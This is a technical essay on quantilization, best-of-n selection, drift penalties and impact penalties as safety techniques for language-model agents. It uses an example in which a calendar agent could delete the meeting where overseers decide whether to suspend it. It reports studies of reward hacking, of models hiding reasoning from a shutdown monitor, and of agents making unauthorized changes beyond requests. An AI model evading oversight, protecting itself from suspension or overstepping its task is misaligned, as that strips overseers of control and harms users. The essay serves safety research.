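Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit achieves more expected utility. The reason is that a quantilizer already makes the highest-ranking actions as likely as the limit allows. The limit also applies to building successors, where utility indifference failed. An agent that accepts any good enough action might build a maximizer, since that would be good enough. A quantilizer will rarely do so if careful people would almost never hand their decisions to a maximizer.

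The guarantee can fail if the utility function leaves out benefits as well as harms. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits an action's true value into the part that $U$ counts and a hidden part, and assumes that the people who demonstrate the task lose at most $k$ on average through the hidden part. The best strategy then depends on what the hidden part can be:

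- If it can only be harmful, a quantilizer has the best guarantee. Its true value is at least its expected $U$ minus $k/q$.
- If hidden losses have a limit but hidden gains don't, either maximizing $U$ or imitating the demonstrators has the best guarantee.
- If neither has a limit, only imitation has any guarantee at all.

For example, in the last case, a surgeon's unusual decisions might include some that save many lives and others that end many, so that together they look harmless. A quantilizer could keep the deadly decisions and drop the life-saving ones.

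Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with faulty rewards. A car between two hills earned reward for being far to the right, but the designer wanted it to finish quickly. A hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, but the designer wanted it to travel forward. In a pinball game, the player could collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey trained the quantilizers to imitate the highest-scoring human recordings, drawn from 901 recordings for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball.

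All the quantilizers beat ordinary reinforcement learning on what the designer wanted. But only the strictest one for the hopping robot, with $q=0.01$, clearly beat plain imitation, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. One of those was pinball, the only task covered by the theoretical guarantee, which protects against large losses but doesn't ensure better results than imitation. The networks also only approximated the quantilizers in the theorem.

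### Choosing one step at a time

Suppose a robot stands at a door that has a six-digit lock and that nobody should open. A person pressing keys at random would open it one time in a million. The robot's utility function favours opening the door and ranks each correct digit first. If the robot quantilizes over complete codes with $q=0.1$, it opens the door at most one time in 100,000. If it quantilizes over each digit separately with the same $q$, the top tenth of the ten digits is just the correct one, so the robot opens the door every time.

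Quantilizing each of $T$ steps can make a whole sequence of actions up to $(1/q)^T$ times as likely, which for this lock is a million. To keep the limit at 1,000 over 100 steps, each step would need a $q$ of about 0.93. The robot could then reject only the worst 7% of its options at each step, which leaves little room for improvement. According to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games.

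The alternative is to quantilize once, over complete plans. Each plan has to include the agent's responses to whatever might happen, and the base distribution has to give the probability that a careful person would follow it. Knowing how often people take each action isn't enough, because individually harmless actions can add up to a harmful plan.

### Best-of-n with a language model

Quantilization suits language models best of the four techniques. A language model is already a distribution over texts, and software can sample from it as often as needed, whereas for a robot somebody would have to collect demonstrations and fit a distribution to them. A language model can also write a whole plan, program or proof at once, so quantilization can select among complete outputs. It still needs a score for each output, which could come from a reward model or another language model.

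To approximate a quantilizer with $q=0.01$, the scaffold could draw 1,000 plans, keep the ten with the highest scores and choose one of those at random. Developers more often use best-of-n, which draws $n$ outputs and keeps the single best. This obeys almost the same guarantee. Let $p$ be the probability that the model produces a particular output in one draw. Best-of-n can return that output only if it appears at least once among the $n$ draws, so

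$$P(\text{returned}) \;\le\; 1-(1-p)^n \;\le\; np$$

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses the first of these bounds. The second shows that best-of-n makes an output at most $n$ times as likely, the same limit as for a quantilizer with $q=1/n$. The argument also works if $p$ is the total probability of a set of outputs, such as all programs that would delete the user's files. With best-of-1,000, a one-in-a-million disaster happens at most one time in a thousand, even if the score was designed to favour it.

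Best-of-n selects slightly worse outputs on average than a true quantilizer with the same limit on how much it can raise any output's probability. With $q=0.1$, a quantilizer can make an output at most ten times as likely as the model does, and its choice is on average at the 95th percentile of the model's outputs. Best-of-10 has the same limit but averages the 91st percentile, because about 35% of the time none of its ten draws is in the top tenth.

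The limits for separate steps still multiply. If an agent calls the model 50 times during a task and the scaffold applies best-of-10 to each call, the limit for the whole task is $10^{50}$, which is too large to be useful. To apply best-of-n to the whole task, the scaffold would have to run the task $n$ times in isolated copies of the environment and release only one result. That could work for changing a program, but not for negotiating by email.

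### Training with a penalty for drift

Developers often change the model instead of selecting among its outputs. They train it to earn higher scores but subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of how many times likelier the new model makes its own outputs than the original did. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give the policy that this training would ideally produce. In the notation used here, with $r(y)$ for the score of output $y$ and $\kappa$ for the weight of the penalty, it is

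$$\pi(y)=\frac{D(y)\,e^{r(y)/\kappa}}{Z}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is at least $e^{r_{\min}/\kappa}$, so no output becomes more than $e^{(r_{\max}-r_{\min})/\kappa}$ times as likely as before. This limit depends on the range of the scores, whereas best-of-n depends only on their order.

Suppose $\kappa$ is 0.2 and every output scores 0.5, except for a disastrous one-in-a-million output that the reward model mistakenly scores 3. The ideal trained policy produces the disaster 21% of the time, compared with at most 0.1% for best-of-1,000. If the developers had capped all scores at 1, the trained policy would have produced it only about 12 times in a million. So a penalty for drift can be safer than heavy selection, but only if the scores stay within a narrow range.

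A low KL divergence doesn't guarantee that a rare disaster stays unlikely, because the divergence is an average. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper limit of $\log n-(n-1)/n$ on the divergence for best-of-n, or 5.9 for $n=1{,}000$. A different policy with the same divergence could produce the one-in-a-million disaster about 48% of the time.

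### When more selection makes results worse

Limiting rare disasters doesn't guarantee good ordinary results. Khalaf and colleagues use the winner's curse to explain why. The highest bidder at an auction has probably overestimated what the item is worth, and the highest-scoring output has probably benefited from an error in the score. They prove that, under certain conditions, as selection gets stronger, true quality either keeps rising, keeps falling, or changes direction exactly once. They call reward hacking inevitable, but the theorem doesn't show that, because it allows quality to keep rising.

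In a controlled test, they generated 60,000 responses to a single summarization prompt. They set the true reward equal to the reward model's score, except among the highest-scoring responses, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. As $n$ grew, the true reward of best-of-n's choices rose and then fell. Even when only the top 5% of responses had this reversed relationship, a softer selection method did about 10% better than best-of-n once $n$ reached about 50.

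This method, soft best-of-n, chooses one of the $n$ draws at random, favouring higher scores. Another variant, best-of-Poisson, keeps the highest-scoring draw, as best-of-n does, but picks the number of draws at random. An output must be drawn before it can be chosen, so either method can multiply its probability by at most the average number of draws.

The researchers' tuning method, HedgeTune, relies on there being a single turning point. From a sample of outputs that have both a reward-model score and a true score, it calculates the selection strength beyond which further increases stop helping. The researchers also tested the three selection methods with reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with 25% noise in the labels. They used a larger reward model as a proxy for true quality, and each trained model scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Tuning found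 the peak in cases where quality rose and then fell. If selecting by the trained model's score always lowered quality, the best choice was no selection.

HedgeTune partly answers how a quantilizing agent could set its own threshold, a question that *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) left open. However, it needs some true scores for calibration. Developers can get these for summaries by paying for a better judge, but they can hardly collect them for disasters that have never happened.

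Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, change the score instead of the amount of selection. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. They then subtract the prediction error from each answer's score, a penalty they call caution, because a large error means the answer is probably unlike anything the small network has seen. They test this with a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, drawing up to 512 answers per question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best number of draws, then at 512.

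| Test | Reward model | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

Caution prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, the only test whose questions were used to train the small network. On the other two tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar-looking answer worked best, so using the reward model made the results worse. Some of the benefit of caution may come from filtering out badly formatted answers. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer near the top of 1,000, and caution moved it down to 996th, probably because the answer didn't follow the required format.

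Yu and colleagues contrast this with an earlier remedy that, much like a quantilizer, keeps the whole distribution of selected answers close to the model's own. It prevents the decline as the number of draws grows, but has difficulty outperforming ordinary best-of-n at its best setting.

### Selecting actions for a robot

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. A simulated robot handled objects near obstacles and human hands in 60 test cases, each run ten times. At every decision, the robot sampled up to 75 short sequences of movements. A checking program simulated each sequence, scored it with equal weight on safety and progress, and chose the one with the highest score. The researchers then gave the checker one of three faults: errors of about 10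 cm in the predicted positions of objects, a simulated arm that responded too weakly, or one that responded too strongly.

| | One draw | 75 draws, perfect checker | 75 draws, faulty checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that completed the task safely | 43.8% | 49.8% | 47.0% |
| Runs with a safety violation | 10.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

On average, selection with a faulty checker still helped a little, but it did harm in some groups of tasks. With the arm that responded too strongly, safe completion of the hardest tasks near people fell from 82% with 30 draws to 70% with 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. The researchers picked out these groups after seeing the results, so this is evidence that selection can do harm, but not of how often it does.

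More worryingly, the checker chose unsafe actions more often as the number of draws increased. The researchers used the same recorded decisions, with errors in the predicted positions, and had the checker reject every action it predicted to be unsafe. It still chose an unsafe action in 95 decisions with 5 draws and in 161 with 75. A stricter safety rule wouldn't help, because the checker had wrongly predicted that these actions were safe.

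Soft best-of-n helped modestly. With the weakly responding arm, it raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% and reduced violations from 7.8% to 5.2%, but no single setting worked best for every fault. Refitting the weights on safety and progress gave mixed results, and for the position errors the fitted weight on safety was zero.

Quantilization's guarantee offers almost no protection here. The robot chose a new sequence every five time steps in runs of up to 200, so it could make 40 selections, and the guarantee limited the increase in violations over a whole run only to a factor of $75^{40}$, or about $10^{75}$. Even with one selection per run, it would have allowed a 75-fold increase in violations, which already occurred in 10% of runs. The $1/q$ guarantee is useful only when the harm is already very rare, and none of these experiments tested it on such a harm.

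### Whether the base distribution is safe

*Embedded Agency* raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. The usual answer is human behaviour, which a language model trained only to predict human text approximates fairly closely. But that text includes lies, crimes and stories about treacherous machines. Developers also train their agents further with reinforcement learning, and best-of-n then limits only how far outputs depart from the resulting model. If half of that model's outputs would sabotage its own monitoring, choosing among 100 of them offers no protection.

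RyanCarey (2021), in *RyanCarey's Shortform*, suggests treating a language model as a quantilizer of human writing, with $q$ equal to the probability that a human would have written the prompt. Most detailed prompts are extremely unlikely, so the guarantee relative to ordinary human writing is very weak. Asking for the work of a scientist more brilliant than any who has lived moves the model even further from anything people have done.

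One reply is that quantilization was meant only to be safer than maximizing, for tasks where the base distribution is safe and already succeeds fairly often. This seems right, but it limits the technique to fairly modest improvements. If careful people would find a working plan once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer needs a $q$ of about one in a billion to find it reliably, and its guarantee then allows a billion times as much harm as the base distribution would cause.

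### Whether anyone can train a quantilizer

Best-of-1,000 takes about 1,000 times as much computation as a single answer, so developers would prefer a network that behaves like a quantilizer without repeated sampling. Training such a network is an open problem, according to one of the writers in a discussion of risk-averse AI in the newsletter of the research organization Forethought.

Kolb's *Scalable Soft Optimization*, a project proposal without results, suggests setting a target for the total reward and giving the agent almost no credit for exceeding it, while keeping its behaviour close to a reference policy. This approximates sampling from the reference policy's successful runs when the world is predictable. But in an unpredictable world, a run can succeed through luck, and an agent that imitates successful runs may take risks as if it could control chance outcomes. Taylor's version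 avoids this by ranking whole policies by their expected utility, but Kolb sees no feasible way to break that ranking down into individual actions.

Developers can also train a model to imitate its own best-of-n outputs. Repeating this would weaken the guarantee in the same way as quantilizing each step, even if the imitation were perfect. After three rounds of best-of-100, an output could be a million times as likely as in the original model.

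### The cost in performance

In Google DeepMind's safety plan, Shah and colleagues reject quantilization. They expect it to reduce performance significantly, because it restricts the agent's planning and execution everywhere, and they don't think the extra safety justifies that loss. They prefer to limit how far ahead an agent plans, which needn't hurt its performance on short tasks.

The objection is strongest where the score is reliable. If a computer can check a proof, rejecting a correct one because the model rarely writes such proofs adds very little safety. When scores are unreliable, limiting selection may not reduce performance. On GSM8K, choosing among 512 answers by the reward model alone gave worse results than choosing among fewer. In the robot experiments, even with a perfect checker, five draws achieved nearly all the improvement in safe completion that 75 did. But these results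 compare different amounts of selection from a fixed model. A developer deciding whether to adopt quantilization would compare it with further reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to do things it would almost never have produced in any number of draws.

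## What a language-model agent offers in place of a utility function and a world model

Quantilization needs only samples and a score. The other three techniques need more, and whether an agent can supply it depends on how the agent was built. An ordinary office task shows where each of these inputs might come from.

An office manager asks an agent to tidy a team's shared calendar by removing duplicates and resolving clashes. The calendar has a weekly entry called "Agent review", when two administrators read the agent's logs and decide whether to suspend it. This week the review clashes with a project meeting. Nobody came to the last two reviews, so the entry looks obsolete. The agent could delete the entry, move the project meeting, or write to both organizers and wait for a reply.

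An explicit agent that valued tidy calendars, and expected to tidy more of them if nobody suspended it, would delete the review. An engineer could prevent this by editing its objective, its world model or its search. A language-model agent instead has at least eight places where a technique might be applied. They differ in whether they supply an objective, a forecast or a choice, in whether the agent's behaviour depends on them, and in how easily the network can reach the same result by a route they don't cover.

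### Scores and instructions

The training reward supplies an objective only during training. Developers could subtract points whenever the agent deletes a review from a practice calendar. But if the network learned to spare reviews only where a penalty seemed likely, it might delete them from the real calendar, where developers would have no reward to edit.

A reward model or verifier can score plans while the agent is working. It might be a program that counts the remaining clashes between meetings, or a second language model that rates each plan out of 100. This is the closest thing to a utility function that an engineer can inspect and change. But it affects the agent's behaviour only if the scaffold uses the score to choose among plans the network has already written. The network can also write plans that exploit the score. If the verifier counts only clashes between confirmed meetings,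 marking every meeting as tentative brings the count to zero.

Scores from a language model may not behave like utilities. If a model values one offer at $30 and another at $20, it should also name $10 as fair compensation for getting the second instead of the first. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) applies checks of this kind and finds that the judgments are inconsistent. Inconsistent differences are a bigger problem for utility indifference and AUP, which subtract one value from another, than for quantilization, which uses only the ranking.

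Written instructions describe an objective in words, such as "never remove the Friday review". Behaviour often depends heavily on them, as the shutdown tests with maths problems showed. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) found that changing only the prompt greatly reduced how often models disguised their reasoning to keep a monitor from shutting them down. More abstract instructions are less reliable. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked language models to rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, then gave each model its own ranking as a standing instruction while it resolved moral dilemmas. Many of the models followed their rankings less closely than they had without the instruction.

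An agent can also follow the wording of an instruction while defeating its purpose, for example by keeping the review but removing the administrators from the invitation. At work, the agent sees only an entry in a list of meetings and has to recognize what the entry is for. Asking it beforehand whether it would accept a suspension does not test whether it can do so.

### Where the agent's choice can be changed

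At each step, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, and software draws one of them. Each probability is the chance of choosing that word, not a forecast of what will follow from the choice. For example, a 90% probability on "delete" doesn't mean that deletion has a 90% chance of turning out well.

The agent's behaviour depends entirely on these numbers, but an engineer usually wants the probability of an act, and countless texts can lead to the same act. The practical way to estimate that probability is to run the task many times on copies of the calendar. If the agent never deletes the review in 100 runs, the true rate could still be about 3%. As with quantilization, limiting each step separately can fail. For instance, the network might rename the review "Hold" and later delete all the holds.

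If the scaffold samples several plans from the network before acting, it can choose from a list of candidate actions. It can also add plans that the network didn't propose, such as doing nothing. If the scaffold runs only plans on the list, the agent's behaviour depends on what the list contains. But if every plan from the network deletes the review, the scaffold can only choose one of those or do nothing.

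The tool layer is the software that carries out the agent's commands. It can record the calendar before and after each edit, undo an edit, or hold a deletion until somebody approves it. This provides a record of changes and a way to block the agent's choices, but it doesn't predict their effects. These controls may also not cover every way of causing the same result. An agent that can't delete the review might still email the administrators to say it's cancelled.

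Checking one command at a time also misses many harmful actions. Deleting the Friday review is harmless if the administrators have already moved it to Thursday, but the command is the same whether or not they have. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) tests this problem with 100 pairs of office workflows. Both workflows in a pair end with the same action, which breaks a company policy in one and complies with it in the other. A language model that saw only the final action caught 9% of the violations. It caught 96% when it also had the earlier steps and records such as approvals, and used them to work out the current state of the workflow.

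The 9% is low partly because the researchers kept only cases in which no single action revealed the violation. But access to the earlier steps wasn't enough by itself. A rule-based check that read them without working out the state left 92% of the violations in place.

### Forecasts from outside the network

To predict an action's effects, the scaffold needs a simulator or a second model. For a calendar, it can apply each plan to a copy and see exactly what the calendar would contain. The copy can't show whether the administrators will notice that the review is gone, or whether they would have suspended the agent. A second language model could estimate that, though probably not very well.

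If the scaffold chooses by such a forecast, it restores one part of the explicit agent. An engineer could then imitate Holtman's counterfactual planning and make the simulator predict no suspension whatever the agent does. Deleting the review would then score no higher than moving the project meeting. But editing the simulator doesn't change the predictions implicit in the network that wrote the plans. If those predictions include a suspension, all three of the network's plans may still delete the review. The network could also tend to produce plans whose harm the simulator doesn't cover.

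The robot that Khattar and colleagues tested fits this description well. Its checking program made an explicit forecast for each candidate movement, and the robot's behaviour depended on those forecasts, since faults in the simulation changed what it did.

Cong and colleagues' auditor makes a narrower forecast for an agent that works with documents and messages. It predicts whether the next action would break a policy in the current state. The researchers applied it to four weeks of records from a marketing agent at an online retailer, then replayed the flagged actions in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, to confirm that each would have broken a policy. Only 8% of the agent's outcomes had violated a policy, but many of its proposed actions would have, for instance by sending a draft with internal prices to an outside platform.

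This audit took place after the marketing agent had acted, so it didn't affect the agent's choices. It could probably run beforehand, since a check typically took 0.4 seconds and cost about $0.003. Even then, it would give only a yes-or-no answer about policy, which is much less than AUP or utility indifference needs.

An agent can also write a forecast before acting, such as "nobody will miss this meeting". People can read the forecast, but the same network also chooses the action, and that choice may depend on something else unless the scaffold calculates it from the forecast.

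### Plans inside the network

The network's own expectations, and anything it has that resembles an objective, must be somewhere in its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. The Sokoban network showed that plans can exist without a separate planner, and there is similar evidence for language models, though over shorter distances. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), models from the Qwen-3 family completed sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". In the largest model analysed, patterns of activity that stood for "accountant" were already active before the model wrote "an". Switching these patterns off made "an" less likely, and amplifying them in cases where a model had failed made "an" much more likely, so the planned word influenced the word before it. The models did little planning further ahead when they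 wrote rhyming couplets. Hanna and Ameisen also describe an earlier experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku chose "rabbit" as a rhyme in advance and wrote a line about hunger that led up to it.

Rhyme planning allows a clean test of whether an engineer who can read a plan can also change it, though planning a rhyme is very different from planning to avoid a review. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained simple classifiers on models from three families. In the largest model of each family, the classifiers could predict the coming rhyme from the network's activity at the end of the first line. They then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B hardly ever did, because they were still taking the rhyme from the last word of the line.

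An engineer who found the plan "delete the review" in an agent's activations would have to check whether the agent's behaviour depended on that copy of the plan. If developers then trained the network until their detector stopped finding such plans, the network might have learned to represent them in another way.

### What the four techniques could use

The table has an entry wherever one of the eight places could supply something that one of the four techniques needs. An entry does not mean that anyone has shown the combination to be safe.

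| Place | Supplies | Utility indifference | Path-specific objectives | AUP | Quantilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Objective, in training only | A correction added to the reward | Reward computed with the protected part on its default course | A penalty subtracted from the reward | Training on selected outputs |
| Reward model or verifier | A score for each plan | Scores with and without a suspension, but not the agent's own values | A score that ignores changes to the protected part | Scores for other goals, in place of action values | The ranking |
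| Output probabilities | Choice | – | – | – | The base distribution |
| List of candidate actions | Choice | A place to apply the corrected score | A place to apply the altered score | A place to apply the penalty and add "do nothing" | The samples to choose from |
| Simulator or second model | Forecast | What follows with and without a suspension | The default course of the protected part | What follows from acting and from doing nothing | A better ranking |
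| Tool layer | Record of changes; veto | A definite suspension event | The current state of the protected part | A record of what changed | A block on unselected actions |
| Written instructions | Objective, in words | A request to be indifferent | A request to ignore certain gains | A request to limit side effects | A different base distribution |
| Internal activations | Possibly all three | Utilities, if anyone could find the ones the agent uses | The agent's own causal model, if anyone could find it | Action values, if anyone could find them | – |

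For a task as contained as tidying a calendar, an engineer could build rough versions of path-specific objectives and AUP into the scaffold, using a score, a simulator and a record of changes. These parts don't supply the correction that utility indifference needs, because it has to match what the agent itself would lose by being suspended, and a verifier measures only how tidy the calendar is.

### Utility functions inferred from choices

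One way to find that number is to infer it from the agent's preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid strike, and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them. They asked most questions ten times and presented the two options in both orders.

They then fitted a statistical model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average $\mu$ with a spread of $\sigma$. The probability that the language model prefers $x$ to $y$ is

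$$P(x \succ y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts the gap between the averages, measured in units of their combined spread, into a probability. Suppose the combined spread is 1. If a model prefers a calendar with one clash to a calendar without the review 84% of the time, the gap is 1. If it does so 98% of the time, the gap is about 2.

Larger models gave more consistent answers. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes showed circular preferences. Classifiers trained on the models' internal activations predicted the fitted utilities almost as well as the choices did. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time. Larger models were also less favourable towards futures in which somebody had reversed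 their strongest preferences. Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

The utilities hardly changed when the researchers translated the questions, added typing errors or put them after pages of unrelated software logs. They are less stable when the model compares outcomes while doing another task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to compare 50 outcomes, either with no surrounding task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The rankings were similar overall, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

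The sizes of the utilities varied more than their order. For a typical pair of outcomes, the ratio between their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. Outcomes involving human life and the model's own survival were among the least stable. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, in two when writing a video script, and in none in the other three contexts. Trhlik and colleagues don't settle whether the model's preferences changed or only its guess about what the user wanted. Either way, a utility indifference correction that was exact in one context would be wrong in another.

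Forcing a choice may also create preferences that weren't there. When Mahajan and colleagues let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to questions about values, the share of neutral answers ranged from 48% to 100% across models. Mazeika and colleagues partly allow for this by averaging over both orders of the options. They found that models without a preference tend to pick the same letter whichever option it stands for, so averaging turns those answers into a tie.

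Still, the fitted functions have some predictive value. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026), language models played three games in which private gain conflicted with the good of the group or the environment. A model of preferences and decision habits fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others. Preferences measured with standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not consistently help. This suggests that an engineer who wants to predict how the office agent will treat the review would do better to watch it manage calendars than to ask it to compare hypothetical outcomes.

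### Why nobody can edit a fitted utility function

A choice depends on both an objective and a forecast, so the same choice can fit many objectives, and anyone who wants to infer the agent's objective has to know its forecast. Suppose the agent deletes a meeting that looks like a duplicate. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that somebody needs the meeting, deleting it makes sense as long as a wrongful deletion is less than 99 times as bad as leaving a duplicate in place. If it thinks the chance is 20%, a wrongful deletion must be less than four times as bad.

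In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure language models' beliefs and preferences separately. They gave the models medical cases and asked in one conversation for the probability of an illness, and in another for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. From these answers they estimated how much weight each model gave to avoiding a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. The estimated weights matched between 61% and 82% of a model's decisions, while the weights the models themselves reported matched between 24% and 60%.

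When the researchers put the correct probability of illness into the prompt, the models began to act as if deferring were more costly, apparently just because the prompt contained a probability. If the forecast and the objective were separate parts, the probability would have replaced the forecast without changing the objective, and the costs fitted to the earlier decisions would have predicted how much the decisions improved. The correlation between predicted and actual improvement was −0.26 with those costs and 0.75 with costs fitted to the new decisions. Stating the desired costs in the prompt worked better, but the fitted costs often fell short of the target or overshot it, and sometimes moved the wrong way.

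A fitted function is an observer's record of what the agent chose, so if an engineer changes the utility of losing the review from −2 to −200, the agent will behave exactly as before. Mazeika and colleagues describe a method for "rewriting" utilities by training the model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 10,000 preference questions to answer as a simulated citizens' assembly would, which raised its agreement with the assembly on other questions from 73.2% to 90.6%. The training altered the weights, and the researchers then measured the new preferences. This method may be useful, but it has the same limitation as any training reward.

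Utility indifference would also require compensating the agent with something that affects its behavior. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, come close to testing whether fitted utility would work. They fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted 94% of further choices between outcomes. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Other language models judged the entries without seeing the promise. Entries written for an outcome the model ranked highly beat entries written for one it ranked low 51.2% of the time, no better than chance.

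Telling the models directly how important it was to perform well raised the figure to 76.8%, so they were able to do better work. When winning would fund something plainly harmful, the entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with unsponsored entries. *Value Leakage* (2026) also reports that how long models persist at a task that earns a donation depends on who receives it. So outcomes can affect how hard a model works, but the fitted utilities in Zhou and Ackerman's experiments didn't predict which outcomes would do so.

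## Impact penalties computed from the scores of outside models

AUP computes its impact penalty by comparing the scores of one action with those of another, and those scores could come from an outside model instead of the agent's own utilities. A recent method takes its scores from an outside model, and current agents cause enough side effects to make this worth trying.

### How often agents do more than the user asked

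*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Eleven language models attempted each task once, and in 15.2% of runs they made at least one change that the user hadn't authorized. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Models that completed more tasks didn't tend to make fewer unauthorized changes. For example, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 reached their goals about equally often, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorized changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%.

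Each task comes with a starting state, a test of whether the agent reached the goal, and a list of the changes that the request permits. After a run, a program extracts every successful change from the record of tool calls, replays them on a copy of the starting state, and flags any that are not on the list. No language model judges the result. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint, and four of the 11 models sent the reply and then commented on a linked support ticket. The comment may well be harmless, but the benchmark measures whether changes were permitted, not whether they did damage. If only changes visible outside the office count, the overall rate falls to 7.6%.

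Among runs that reached their goal, 12.8% included an unauthorized change, but this figure overstates how often agents complete a task and also cause a side effect. In 45 of the tasks, the request is ambiguous (for example, two emails fit the description), and the agent should ask before changing anything. The goal test passes automatically on these tasks, which account for 192 of the 252 successful runs with an unauthorized change. On the other tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change.

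Coding agents have the same problem. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave four products 500 harmless requests, such as tidying a folder that also held the only copy of some passwords. The three products that rarely stop for approval overstepped the request in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and the model inside it. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. Claude Code never overstepped in a set of scenarios that stated what it was allowed to touch, but it did in 17.1% of them once the researchers removed that text.

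*VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 150 coding tasks. The agents completed 95.1% of the tasks, but in 58.2% of all runs they completed the task and also caused a particular harm. In one task, the user wants a script that merges two files and can safely run more than once, and the agent makes it safe to rerun by emptying the second file. The researchers chose these tasks because other agents had already caused harm on them, so 58.2% is not an estimate of how often agents cause harm in ordinary use.

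All three benchmarks count side effects after the agent has acted. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), most research on the side effects of language-model agents has taken this approach.

### Replacing action values with scores

Calibrated Collective Oversight, which William Overman and Mohsen Bayati propose in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, applies a penalty while the agent is working. At each step $t$, the agent has a list of candidate actions, including a safe baseline $a_0$, and gives each one a utility $U(s,a)$. Several overseers, which can be smaller models that the developers trust more, also score every candidate. The penalty is

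$$\Delta(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)\right|$$

where $q_i$ is the score from overseer $i$. This is AUP's penalty with the overseers' scores in place of action values. The scaffold then chooses

$$a_t=\arg\max_a\left[U(s_t,a)-\lambda_t\,\Delta(s_t,a)\right]$$

and settles ties in favour of the baseline.

In AUP the designers have to guess a good value for $\lambda$. Here they choose a target $\alpha$ for the average loss, and $\lambda$ adjusts itself. After each action, somebody or something records a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 (no harm) and 1, and the software updates $\lambda$:

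$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how fast $\lambda$ moves. A harmful action raises $\lambda$ sharply and a harmless one lowers it a little.

The calendar agent could have one overseer that scores whether an action stays within the request and another that scores whether it is considerate to colleagues.

| Candidate | Utility | Within the request | Considerate | Penalty |
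|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the review | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 |
| Move the project meeting | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 |
| Write to both organizers and wait (baseline) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

Suppose the same clash comes up every week, the target is 0.1, $\eta$ is 0.2 and $\lambda$ starts at 0. Deleting the review causes a loss of 1 and the other two actions cause none.

| Week | $\lambda$ | Delete | Move | Wait | Choice | New $\lambda$ |
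|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.500 | Delete | 0 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.702 | 0.746 | 0.500 | Move | 0.18 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.1) = 0.16 |
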